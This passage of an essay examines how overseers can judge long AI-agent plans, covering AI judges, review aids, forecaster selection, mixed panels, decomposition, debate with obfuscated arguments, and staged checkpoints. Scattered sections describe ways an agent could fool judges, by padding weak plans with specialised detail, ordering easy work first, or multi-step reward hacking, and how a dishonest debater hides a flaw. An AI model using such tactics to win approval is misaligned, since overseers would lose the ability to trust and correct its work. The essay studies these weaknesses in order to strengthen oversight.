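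AI judges are much cheaper. In AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 cost about 40 cents per recording and looked at an average of 12 screenshots. If a manager used a judge with the same accuracy to screen 100 pieces of work, 90 of them good, the judge would pass about 65 good pieces and one bad one, and flag 25 good pieces and nine bad ones. The manager would have 34 pieces to read instead of 100, but almost three-quarters of those would be fine. Wrongly rejecting good work also does damage when developers use the verdicts to choose training examples.

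A manager who finds that most of the flags are mistaken may start to ignore them. The one bad piece that the judge passes may also be the most serious, since these accuracy figures don't account for how much harm a failure would do. If the judge passed the week-two rounding error, every customer in a tax region could get a wrong invoice. The manager would do better to read the riskiest parts of the work whatever the judge's verdict.

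### Help with finding what matters

Researchers have developed several aids to help overseers find the important parts of a long record, but few have tested them with people. The experiments on explaining plans and working on them with the agent compared people's performance with and without help, but used short tasks.

Pilditch and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, built Transect to make very long agent runs easier to follow. A language model labels each of the agent's outputs with an activity, such as debugging or writing. The reviewer sees the labels on a timeline, alongside token use, messages from people and sub-agents' work, and can open the original text behind any label.

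In the run that produced the paper, the model labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. Reviewing and writing the manuscript used about three-quarters of the tokens. The timeline showed a long early stretch that the agent spent mostly sorting out permissions and tools. Someone who read only the finished paper could easily have missed how little of the effort went into new ideas.

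The labels may be wrong, though. Each output got only one main label, so the model could have missed hypotheses that came up during other work. Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that had done the research, label every output five times, and it gave 82% of them the same research-activity label every time. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but the researchers didn't check them against labels from human experts. They demonstrated Transect on this one run, and that demonstration can't show whether it makes reviewers faster or more accurate.

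In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to pick out the few decisions that a user ought to check. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, consists of software tasks. In some, the researchers changed what a program does in ways that its existing tests don't detect, such as giving credit for answers with a similar meaning when the specification requires an exact match. Others come from real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done. In one, the agent's clean-up would have deleted data the user needed. An AI monitor reads the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision the user should have checked.

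Sun and colleagues' aid groups each request with the actions and responses that followed it, and links back to the original text. Seven of eight AI models got better at identifying the decision in the real sessions when they used the aid, but none scored above 0.52 out of 1. All the monitors in these tests were AI models. The researchers also describe, as illustrations, five real research tasks in which people used the aid to guide their checks, but these don't measure whether people made better judgments.

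People did check the benchmark's answers, and their reviews ended in agreement on 92% to 94% of the items, compared with 40% for students looking for a root-cause step. The two groups had different items and different tasks. The reviewers usually started from a proposed answer and had to confirm or correct it, whereas the students had to find the answer in the record. Checking an answer may be much easier than finding one, as it is with the prime factors of 8,633. If so, an AI system that suggested a few possible root-cause steps could help an auditor a great deal, even if it were often wrong.

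Auditors may accept a plausible suggestion simply because it is in front of them. On Qi and colleagues' coding tasks, the three AI models' suggestions matched the annotators' final answer 31%, 49% and 56% of the time, so the annotators weren't just copying one of the models. But nobody labelled the same trajectories without seeing the suggestions, so their influence is unknown. A company could measure it by giving the same failed projects to two groups of auditors and showing the suggestions to only one group. Some of those projects would need a cause of failure already established by other means, because the suggestions might make the auditors agree more without making them more accurate.

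## Choosing and combining evaluators

A company could also try to improve the judging by picking better judges or combining several opinions. To pick better judges, it needs a sign of good judgment that it can check before the plans have finished. Many companies use seniority, and Jaques's time-span is a more elaborate version of the same idea, but there is no good evidence that either identifies people who judge long plans well. Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence because researchers can compare each person's predictions with many outcomes.

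### Whether good forecasters stay good

The Good Judgment Project ranked its forecasters after each season, which lasted about nine months and included more than 100 questions. It invited the top 2% to become superforecasters and teamed them with each other. If they had just been lucky, most would have dropped back the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70% kept their status from one year to the next.

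Working in elite teams may have helped them. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, avoided this problem by studying 515 of the project's forecasters who worked alone. They split each person's questions randomly into two halves, and accuracy on the two halves correlated at 0.74. The typical tournament question ran for 81 days, almost as long as the billing plan. Skill is less stable over longer periods, and the same review cites correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44 between people's rankings in consecutive seasons.

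The table shows how strongly various signs correlated with accuracy in the same sample. For signs derived from the forecasts themselves, accuracy was measured on a separate set of questions.

| Sign | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| First forecasts close to the group's | 0.52 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Updating forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
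| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| An advanced degree | about 0 |
| Rating oneself an expert | 0 |

A scored record of past predictions is clearly the best sign of a good evaluator, and a CV is close to useless. Atanasov and Himmelstein's review cites a study of clinical trials that comes closest to testing whether project experience helps. Physicians who had worked on a trial predicted its result slightly worse than outside observers did, though chance could explain the difference. The physicians may have been too attached to their own trial. Nothing in the review compares people by the length of the plans they have completed.

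Domain knowledge may still matter more for plans than for world politics, since it helped grant reviewers to spot weak proposals.

### From short plans to long ones

A company can collect a record of evaluators' judgments much faster on short plans than on long ones, so it would help if the same people were good at judging both. In Tetlock's study of political experts, scores on short-term and long-term questions had a correlation of 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. Skill carried over less well between subjects, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.31 between scores on questions inside and outside an expert's specialism.

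These figures are encouraging but may be too high. Many of Tetlock's questions came in pairs about the same country, so one lucky view of that country could improve both scores. His short-term questions also looked one to two years ahead, and nobody has done the same comparison for three-week and twelve-week plans.

A newer tournament has shown no such link so far, but it hasn't yet allowed a real test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that people's accuracy on questions settled by 2025 was unrelated to how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Accurate forecasters therefore disagreed about these risks, and nobody yet knows which side is right. Questions that resolve in 2030 will allow a proper comparison between short-range and medium-range accuracy.

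### An hour of testing

Short tests could help a company choose evaluators without waiting for outcomes. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), 1,194 people took a set of reasoning tests and forecast 36 quantities, such as economic statistics. Their test scores correlated with their forecasting accuracy at about 0.67. One of the most useful tests, which takes two or three minutes, checks whether people wrongly prefer a 9-in-100 chance to a 1-in-10 chance because nine is more than one. In a smaller pilot, 17 minutes of selected tests (correlation 0.61) predicted accuracy nearly as well as the full 103 minutes (0.70).

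These correlations are much higher than the 0.27 for intelligence tests in the table. One likely reason is that Merkle and colleagues tested a wider range of people, while the table covers volunteers keen enough to keep forecasting. The tests are also more informative about weak forecasters than strong ones. They will probably be less useful to a company choosing among experienced managers, who have already passed many such filters.

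*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that adds some real forecasting questions and explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy. The top fifth of test-takers forecast about as well as superforecasters. But a company that hired only from the top quarter would reject a third of known superforecasters. Both tests were built to predict forecasting accuracy, and neither involved judging a plan.

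### The best of five guessers

Choosing people by their record works only if the record is long enough. Approving a plan is most like making a first forecast, and accuracy on first forecasts had a correlation of 0.68 between the two halves of a person's questions, with about 21 questions in each half. If every question is equally informative, the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool for working out how long a test should be, gives the correlation between two sets of n questions as roughly

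r = 0.09n / (1 + 0.09(n − 1))

which is 0.91 for 100 questions, 0.50 for ten and 0.28 for four. A manager who approves one twelve-week plan after another sees about four outcomes a year.

With so few outcomes, the person with the best record may simply be the luckiest. If five people each answer nine yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, they will get half right on average, but the highest of the five scores will average 69%. If the company then gives the top scorer nine new questions, their expected score is 50%.

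This matters for the "best expert" figure in the study by Wen and colleagues, where the five experts on each topic judged only about nine pairs of research methods. Picking the most accurate expert on each topic gave a score of 60%, but the researchers used the same pairs to pick the experts and to score them. If five people guessed independently, the best of them would be expected to score higher than that. The experts' best score may have been lower because they shared some mistakes, which made their records more alike. In any case, the 60% is not evidence that any of the experts could pick the better method 60% of the time on new pairs.

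A real difference in skill is also easy to miss. Suppose one judge is right 65% of the time and four others are guessing. If ties are broken at random, the good judge comes out on top only 46% of the time after nine plans, and about 95% of the time after 100. A company can check its choice by picking the judge who does best on half of the plans and measuring that judge's accuracy on the other half.

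Scoring people against each other instead of against outcomes gives results sooner. Forecasters whose first forecasts were close to the group's tended to be more accurate, and a company could measure that closeness on the day they made their forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a study in which, after 30 questions, the person closer to the group was more accurate on other questions in about 65% of comparisons. But this method penalises anyone who sees a flaw the rest of the group has missed, and a company needs such people when it approves a plan.

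### When votes help

A company that can't tell which judge is best can ask several and go with the majority. If five judges make their errors independently, their majority is right 68% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 41% of the time when each is right 45% of the time. Voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges share. Wen and colleagues' experts tended to prefer mathematically complicated methods, so adding more experts would not have helped on pairs where the simpler method was better.

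Shared errors remove most of the gain from combining judges, even when the judges are better than chance overall. Suppose half of all plans are straightforward and half are misleading, and each judge is right about 80% of the straightforward plans but only 40% of the misleading ones. A single judge is right 60% of the time. A majority of five is right only 63% of the time, compared with 68% if the judges' errors were independent. With 101 judges, the figure falls to about 51%, because the majority is almost always right about the straightforward plans and almost always wrong about the misleading ones.

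Combining opinions can help a great deal when people's errors are mostly independent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it didn't clearly beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. In Si and colleagues' study, more reviewers per research idea might also have revealed some skill.

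Choosing judges who make different mistakes should therefore help. Rietzler and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Noise or Signal?* with 91,423 evaluations of start-ups that applied to a large accelerator, a programme that supports young companies. The accelerator assigned judges at random within groups, so stronger start-ups didn't systematically get more varied panels. Among high-scoring start-ups, panels that mixed investors with entrepreneurs and executives predicted funding and survival better than panels from a single profession. The mixed panels' written comments also covered more aspects of each business.

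Investors also gave lower scores than the others. A start-up judged by three investors would therefore tend to look worse than an equally good one judged by three executives, so a company needs to correct for this before combining scores from different professions.

### When judges disagree

Averaging also hides how far the judges disagreed. A plan that five judges score 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 has the same average as one they score 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, studied 2,650 start-ups in 67 competitions, where at least three judges scored each one from 1 to 7. Differences between judges of the same start-up accounted for 62% of the variation in scores.

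Among start-ups with similar average scores, those that judges disagreed about more were more likely to reach $1 million in yearly revenue. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement was associated with a chance about 5 percentage points higher, compared with about 9 points for the same increase in average score. Start-ups that divided the judges were no more likely to close, so they weren't simply riskier.

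Gius thinks disagreement predicts revenue because competitors can easily copy an idea everybody likes. Airbnb divided investors. Fred Wilson turned it down because he couldn't picture air mattresses on living-room floors replacing hotel rooms, while Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, was enthusiastic. The data fit Gius's explanation fairly well, since disagreement predicted revenue only for the half of start-ups whose descriptions were most unlike the others'. But Gius had revenue estimates for fewer than a quarter of the start-ups, and competition prizes may have helped some of them succeed.

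The result doesn't justify approving every plan that has one champion. Gius warns investors against that rule because disagreement about ordinary ideas is mostly noise. An investor can also afford many failures if one unusual company becomes enormous, but a billing changeover earns nothing extra for being original. If four judges give the billing plan a 6 and one gives it a 2, the fifth judge has probably either misunderstood the plan or found a flaw, and the manager should find out which before averaging the scores.

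Some disagreement among judges comes from unclear writing. When start-ups revised their applications after the first round, disagreement fell by about 20%, even where all the judges in the next round were new. The manager could ask the agent to clarify the part of the plan that divided the judges, then have different people score it again.

### AI models as judges

AI models can already compete with people at some judgments of this kind. *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language models that gathers facts about a start-up, writes arguments for and against investing, and improves them through a simulated debate. On past opportunities from five venture capital funds, the system predicted success with the same precision as the human investors. Precision is the share of chosen companies that succeed, so the result doesn't show how many good companies the system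 or the investors missed. Tests on past deals are also hard to make fair, because a language model may have learned in training how a company fared.

Wen and colleagues' trained model, which narrowly beat their experts, was less accurate when the better idea was not the one more tailored to a specific field. On the full test set, it picked the better idea 62% of the time in those cases, compared with 81% in the others. Those cases may simply be harder. But if the model favours specialised detail, an agent seeking approval could add such detail to a weak plan.

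Small changes in how a person asks a question can also change a model's judgment. Language models often change their choice between two ideas when the order is reversed, so Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave models the same news articles but asked for the forecast in different ways. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.135 when asked directly and 0.199 when asked to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discussed the result. The second score is nearly as bad as the one Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, got when asked directly. Newer models may be steadier than these 2025 ones, but a company should still test its own judge for such effects.

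A more serious problem arises when the judge and the planner have the same blind spots. Suppose a billing plan could contain 100 flaws, and the planning agent finds and fixes 80 of them. A judge based on the same model might catch only those same 80 and miss the 20 that remain. A judge that also catches 80% of flaws, but independently of the planner, would find about 16 of the 20, and a human reader who independently catches only half would find about ten. Real models probably fall somewhere between complete overlap and independence, and even two models from different companies may share many blind spots because they learned from similar text. A judge's accuracy on plans by other authors is therefore weak evidence of how well it checks plans by its own model.

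Someone also has to check the judge. One way is to insert known flaws into old plans and count how many the judge finds, though this covers only flaws that somebody has thought of. Another is for people to read a random sample of the plans the judge approves. If they read 20 and find nothing wrong, up to about 14% of the approved plans could still be flawed, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the readers notice only half of the flawed plans, the limit rises to about 28%. In AgentHorizon, the best AI judge wrongly rejected more than a quarter of the good work, so people should sample rejected plans too. Adding another judge to check the checkers doesn't solve the problem, since that judge also needs checking, and only the plans' outcomes can settle how good the plans are.

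### A way to choose evaluators

The evidence supports a procedure like this for a company that expects to approve many plans like the billing plan:

1. Give the candidates a short reasoning test and drop only those who do very badly. Such tests predict forecasting accuracy, but nobody has tried them on judges of plans lasting several months.
2. Ask the rest to give probabilities for about 100 events in current projects that will be settled within weeks, such as whether fewer than 2% of invoices will disagree at the next checkpoint. Pick the best on half of the questions and confirm the choice on the other half. Forecasting skill does persist, but it is unknown whether skill at predicting checkpoints carries over to the success of a whole twelve-week plan.
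3. Form a panel of about five from different professions, including somebody who has been through a billing changeover. Have them score each plan separately before they discuss it. The start-up evidence supports mixed panels, but nobody has tested them on long plans written by AI agents.
4. Correct for judges who always score high or low, then average the scores. Look into any very low score before approving the plan. The correction is ordinary statistics, but nobody has measured how often a lone objector to a long plan is right.
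5. Add an AI judge built on a different model from the planner's, and test it with planted flaws. Count several runs of the same model as one opinion. Whether a different model catches enough of the planner's mistakes over several months is untested.
6. Record every judge's probability that the plan will succeed, and score it when the plan ends. At four plans a year, this record would take 25 years to reach 100 outcomes, so the company would do better to pool results with other companies that run similar projects.

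## Breaking a long plan into parts that can be judged

Even a well-chosen panel may have to judge a twelve-week plan without having carried one out. The company could instead use decomposition, which means splitting a plan or a judgment into parts, judging the parts separately and combining the results. If the manager could judge several short pieces of work and combine the answers, their lack of experience with longer plans would matter much less.

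### Three ways to split the billing plan

The manager could split the plan into subplans: listing the pricing rules, building the system, comparing invoices, moving customers and shutting down the old system. None takes longer than four weeks, and each can go to a reviewer who knows that kind of work. A database specialist might notice that a batch of customers is too large to move overnight. But every reviewer could easily miss a job that belongs to none of the subplans, such as dealing with half-processed refunds.

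Alternatively, the manager could keep the plan whole and split the judgment into criteria, such as whether the plan covers every group of customers and whether the company can undo each step. To apply the second criterion, the manager would look for choices like the one in week four that rules out a return to the old system in week eleven. This method misses problems that no criterion covers. It also doesn't give the manager the knowledge needed to score a criterion, such as whether three weeks of comparing invoices is enough.

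The manager could also split the plan by time, approving only the work up to the next checkpoint. Inspection at each checkpoint can reveal things that nobody could learn from the plan, such as mistakes in the old system's documentation. But it can't undo irreversible steps already taken or reveal errors that haven't shown up yet.

### When splitting an estimate helps

The classic experiments on decomposition tested numerical estimates rather than plans. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 people estimate ten quantities. Some guessed each quantity directly, while others guessed components they could multiply to get the answer. In the table, an error of 10 means that the typical answer was ten times too high or too low.

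| Quantity | Error when guessed directly | Error when split |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six quantities in the millions or above, although two of those gains could be due to chance. It increased the error for three of the four smaller quantities. People have little feel for huge numbers, so they gain from working with more familiar ones. In the estimate of Argentine immigrants, people were as uncertain about each component as about the total, and the errors multiplied. Multiplying two components that are each 20% too high gives an answer that is 44% too high. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, warns that multiplying components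 is especially risky when their errors are related.

A schedule is less risky because durations add instead of multiplying, so unrelated errors partly cancel out. But if the manager underestimates every part by 20% for the same reason, the total is also 20% too low, and splitting the schedule hasn't made the estimate more accurate.

Splitting a plan also doesn't seem to cure overconfidence. Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, asked advanced programming students to estimate how long whole projects and their subtasks would take them. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' own estimates, and estimating by subtask made no difference.

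### Naming the steps

People may also underestimate a job because they forget some of its steps. In *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004), Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed everyone they had to buy for gave longer estimates. Because people usually underestimate such tasks, longer estimates tend to be more accurate.

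But the effect depends on which steps somebody names. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 152 students how long they would need to format a document. Students gave shorter estimates when the question mentioned a quick step, adding italics and bold, than when it mentioned a slow one, inserting phonetic symbols, or no steps at all. In another experiment, people expected getting ready for a date to take longer if the question mentioned the first step, taking off their jogging clothes, than if it mentioned the last, putting on their chosen outfit. If this carries over to plans, an agent could make its schedule look more generous by describing the quick final steps in detail.

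Other tests have had mixed results. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) write in *Backward planning* that naming the steps helps less when a task has few parts, when the parts are easy or when the task is far in the future. A long plan has many parts, but most of them are far off. In an online experiment, Huang (2021) found no benefit from naming the steps.

Wiese and colleagues had more success by having people plan from the finish back to the start. In four experiments, these people predicted later finishing times than people who planned forwards. In the one experiment that recorded actual finishing times, the backward planners' predictions were also less biased. The manager could try this by starting at the shutdown in week twelve and asking what must be true the day before. But the people in these experiments planned their own short tasks, and reading somebody else's plan backwards may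 not help as much.

### Scoring the parts before the whole

Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed a procedure for splitting large business decisions into criteria. They call it the Mediating Assessments Protocol, and described it in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). For the billing plan it would work roughly like this:

1. Before anyone scores the plan, the company lists the few assessments that should decide the matter, such as coverage, reversibility and the realism of the schedule.
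2. People make each assessment separately, from evidence, and where possible by comparison with other projects. "More reversible than four in five of our past projects" means more than "good".
3. Only when every score is in does the panel discuss the plan as a whole and decide. It doesn't have to follow the average.

Judging each part separately is meant to keep a first impression from influencing every score. The reviewers of AI research ideas needed something like this, because their overall scores mostly followed how excited they were about an idea.

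The protocol grew out of Kahneman's time in the Israeli army, where he redesigned the interviews for new recruits. Interviewers had to score six traits one at a time, and the combined scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had. The interviewers' intuitive overall rating, given after the six scores, was just as accurate. Later research on hiring supports the approach. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) estimates that the average correlation with job performance is 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

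Hiring is a favourable case, though, because employers fill similar jobs repeatedly and can learn which traits matter. A company approving its first twelve-week changeover has to guess which assessments to make. The evidence for the protocol comes mainly from interviews. Only a comparison of plans' actual outcomes would show whether the protocol works as well for plans.

### Grading agents with a checklist

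Researchers often grade AI agents with a rubric, a list of criteria that the work either meets or doesn't. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics averaging about eight criteria each for 133 phone tasks, such as finding the bank charge and receipt for a takeaway order and noting any difference in price. Four people graded 128 runs between them, and a language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, graded the same runs from the full record.

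The model and the human grader disagreed on 13% of the criteria. They never disagreed on whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but only 27 criteria were of that kind. They disagreed on about 12% of criteria about opening an app or sending something, 15% of those about reporting an answer, and 16% of a mixed group that mostly required interpretation. Apart from taps, the differences between these rates are small enough to be chance. Some of the disagreements may have been the human graders' mistakes, especially on criteria open to interpretation.

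Splitting the verdict into criteria didn't make it more reliable. The model agreed with people on 86% of the criteria and 89% of the simple verdicts on whether the agent had done the task.

A good rubric score can also hide a failure. In one run, an agent found the price and arrival time of a taxi but stopped before requesting it, and still met 80% of the criteria. In its better set-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 met 81% of the criteria on average but completed only 52% of the tasks. A company that scored the billing plan this way should make some criteria compulsory, such as having a way back to the old system, so that high marks elsewhere can't make up for failing them.

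Jang and colleagues also tried having the model judge each step from its own screenshot, counting a criterion as met if any step seemed to meet it. The model then passed 188 criteria that people had marked as failed, compared with 79 when it read the whole record. Partial progress looked like success more often when the model couldn't see what came next. None of the runs was longer than 50 steps, so the study doesn't show how rubrics perform on weeks of work.

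### Summarising a book from its parts

In 2021, OpenAI made an early attempt to supervise long AI work in pieces. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each level, people could judge the model's work without reading the whole book.

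The researchers then asked people who had read the books to rate the final summaries out of seven. Summaries written by people averaged about six, a score the best model's summaries received only 5% of the time. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. When a model summarises one passage, its input doesn't show that a minor remark will matter 300 pages later.

Later models could read a whole novel at once, but people still needed a way to check the result. Yekyung Kim and colleagues (*FABLES*, 2024) hired readers of 26 recent books to check 3,158 claims in AI summaries of them. About one claim in ten was wrong even in the most accurate model's summaries, and AI judges were poor at finding the false claims. The readers also pointed out important events the summaries left out, which nobody can find by checking a summary's claims one at a time.

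### When every part passes

Omissions are one example of a general objection to decomposition, which is that every part can be acceptable when the whole is not. It could happen to the billing plan as follows:

1. The manager gives each of the five subplans to a reviewer who is an expert in that kind of work.
2. Each reviewer assumes that the earlier subplans will deliver what they promise, since checking this would mean reviewing those subplans too.
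3. Each reviewer correctly concludes that their subplan would work on that assumption.
4. The manager takes the five approvals as approval of the whole plan, although no reviewer has checked that the assumptions are true, that the subplans are compatible or that nothing is missing.

Several parts of a plan may rest on the same wrong premise. If the agent misreads the rounding rule in week two, it may use the wrong rule both to build the system and to write the program that compares invoices. The two would then be consistent with each other, so the comparison could miss the error, just as the wrong lodging price passed every check of the trip to Fort Lauderdale.

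The fault may instead be in an interaction between parts, such as the one between week four and week eleven. Five subplans have only ten pairs to check, but the plan's 48 steps have 1,128, and some problems involve three or more steps. The fault may also be an omission, like the missing refunds, and then there is no part for a reviewer to reject.

Another reviewer can check how the parts fit together. This helps, but that reviewer has to think about all twelve weeks, which splitting the plan was supposed to avoid.

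### A flaw that nobody can find

Researchers have studied a harder version of this problem in debate, a proposed way for people to judge answers they couldn't check alone. Two AI systems argue about an answer and break their arguments into smaller claims until they disagree about something a person can check. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe trials in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew little physics. Barnes and Christiano fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For example, a debater could combine true claims into a misleading argument, so they let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the conclusion.

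Researchers studying debate couldn't fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater says that 8,633 is prime. This would be true if none of the 24 primes below its square root, which is about 93, divided it. The debater therefore makes 24 claims, that 2 doesn't divide 8,633, that 3 doesn't, and so on up to 89. Only the last is false, so a judge who checks one claim at random will find nothing wrong 96% of the time.

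Anyone can check 24 claims, but the list for a 600-digit number would be far too long for any computer to check. Quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime without finding what divides it. Both debaters may therefore know that the argument is wrong without knowing where. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long, sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which every step that anyone checks is correct.

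Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably learn to distrust this particular trick, but they constructed similar arguments for every physics question they were studying. In their recipe, a debater defends a false answer by picking a related statement that has about a 50% chance of being true, then claiming both that it is true and that it implies the answer. In the simplest, purely logical version, exactly one of the two claims is false. The debater then defends each claim the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of them false, and a judge who checks 20 has about a 2% chance of finding it.

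They didn't test systematically whether other experts could find the flaws. If the problem is as general as they suspect, people can trust a long argument only when they can check nearly all of it, or when it would still hold despite a few mistakes.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a partial solution. Their critic no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes like this:

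1. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into a few claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives probabilities for the claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives probabilities for those. If the new probabilities imply a different figure for the original claim, the prover gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for having named the wrong one.
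5. They repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge. The points at stake grow with each round, and the person's verdict decides the last and largest set, so that an honest prover can win back whatever it lost earlier.

In the prime-number example, the estimator can estimate that exactly one of the 24 claims is false, with a 1-in-24 chance for each. It then rejects the argument as a whole but rates every claim as probably true. The prover can gain much only by pointing to a badly wrong probability, and it can't identify the false claim either. If it picks a claim at random, it will usually pick a true one, for which the estimator was off by only about four percentage points.

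The estimator can treat an honest argument in the same way. If a number really is prime and the prover needs all 24 claims to show it, the estimator can again express a little doubt about each claim and a lot about the conclusion. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

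An argument that needs all 24 of its claims has a ρ of 24. Suppose instead that an argument concludes that most studies of a drug find it works, and two-thirds of them do. Someone would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is only 4. A billing plan that fails if any of its 48 steps is flawed has a ρ of 48. If the company could absorb any two flawed steps, it would take three to make the plan fail, and ρ would drop to 16. Spare time and ways to undo mistakes would therefore make the plan easier to judge as well as safer.

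The guarantee also assumes that an honest prover knows whether every claim in its argument is true, and that people judge the final claims correctly. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the amount required in the proof grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split, so 24 claims at once would be impractical. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a false argument can still win an individual debate. When no stable argument exists, the method leans toward rejecting the answer, which may be correct.

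The main theorem in the first version had an error caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error and became co-authors of the July 2026 version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments to future work, so they haven't shown whether the method helps real judges.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler kind of debate, in which people answered questions about stories they couldn't read in full. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser who might be lying. But the debaters could quote the story as evidence, and there is no such text to quote about what will happen in the twelfth week of a plan that hasn't started.

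### Paying in stages

Investors handle long plans partly by dividing them into stages. They usually give a start-up enough money to reach its next goal, then decide whether to give it more. Paul Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 companies and found that investors checked more often on those with few physical assets and a lot of research. Outsiders find these companies hardest to assess, and investors recover the least from them if they fail.

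Funding a company in stages seems to help most when investors can't easily watch the work. In *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing*, Xuan Tian (2011) found that investors funded distant companies in more rounds, with less money in each. Companies funded in more rounds were more likely to go public and survive as public companies, but only if they were far from the investor. An overseer who can't read ten million words of an agent's record is in much the same position as a distant investor.

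Stages can also improve the work itself. In *The Planning Fallacy*, Brunnermeier (2008) describes an experiment in which people had three weeks to do three proofreading exercises. Those with weekly deadlines found more errors than those with a single deadline at the end. If the deadlines helped mainly by stopping people from procrastinating, an AI agent may gain less from them.

A checkpoint is useful only if somebody is willing to stop the project. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students chose which of two company divisions should receive research money. When their choice did badly, they gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, more than students gave when their choice had done well or when somebody else had made the first choice. The manager who approved the billing plan may therefore be the wrong person to decide in week nine whether to continue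 it.

### When a checkpoint shortens the plan

A checkpoint reduces how far ahead the manager has to judge only if it can reveal a mistake while there is still time to correct it. If the agent moves a batch of customers in week ten, any wrong invoices will appear within days and the company can move the customers back, so the manager has to look only about a week ahead. But the company can't recover the old records once the agent deletes them, so the manager must judge beforehand whether anyone will ever need them.

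Frequent inspections don't help with results that take a long time to appear either, such as invoices for customers who pay once a year. A rehearsal might show those results sooner. In week nine, while the old system is still running, the agent could set the new system's clock ahead and produce a year of invoices.

Interim results can also mislead. Among start-ups, a strong founding team predicted the first million dollars of funding but not survival. In the billing project, if the comparison program contains the misread rounding rule, it may report that almost every invoice matches. The agent could also move the simplest customers first, which would make the early batches look better than later ones. In training, an agent could learn to take steps that each look harmless to the overseer but together lead to something the overseer would have rejected. Researchers call this multi-step reward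 hacking.

More checkpoints don't solve this if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose half of all such projects would succeed, and a week-nine check passes 90% of those and 30% of the rest. A project that passes has a 75% chance of success. Passing a second, independent check of the same quality would raise that to 90%, but running the same comparison program again would leave it at 75%.

It therefore makes sense to put checkpoints just before irreversible steps and to use evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's work. Before the old system shuts down, for instance, somebody could calculate 50 invoices by hand from the customers' contracts. If 2% of all invoices were wrong, a random 50 would include at least one wrong invoice about 64% of the time. A random sample could easily miss errors confined to one small tax region, so it would be better to take some invoices from every region.

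## Training AI on judgments made before or after the outcome

When an overseer misjudges a plan, the damage is usually limited to that plan, but it can spread much further if a developer uses the overseer's judgments to train an AI agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries many actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards. If the reward is an overseer's approval, the agent learns to do whatever wins approval, including things the overseer approves by mistake.

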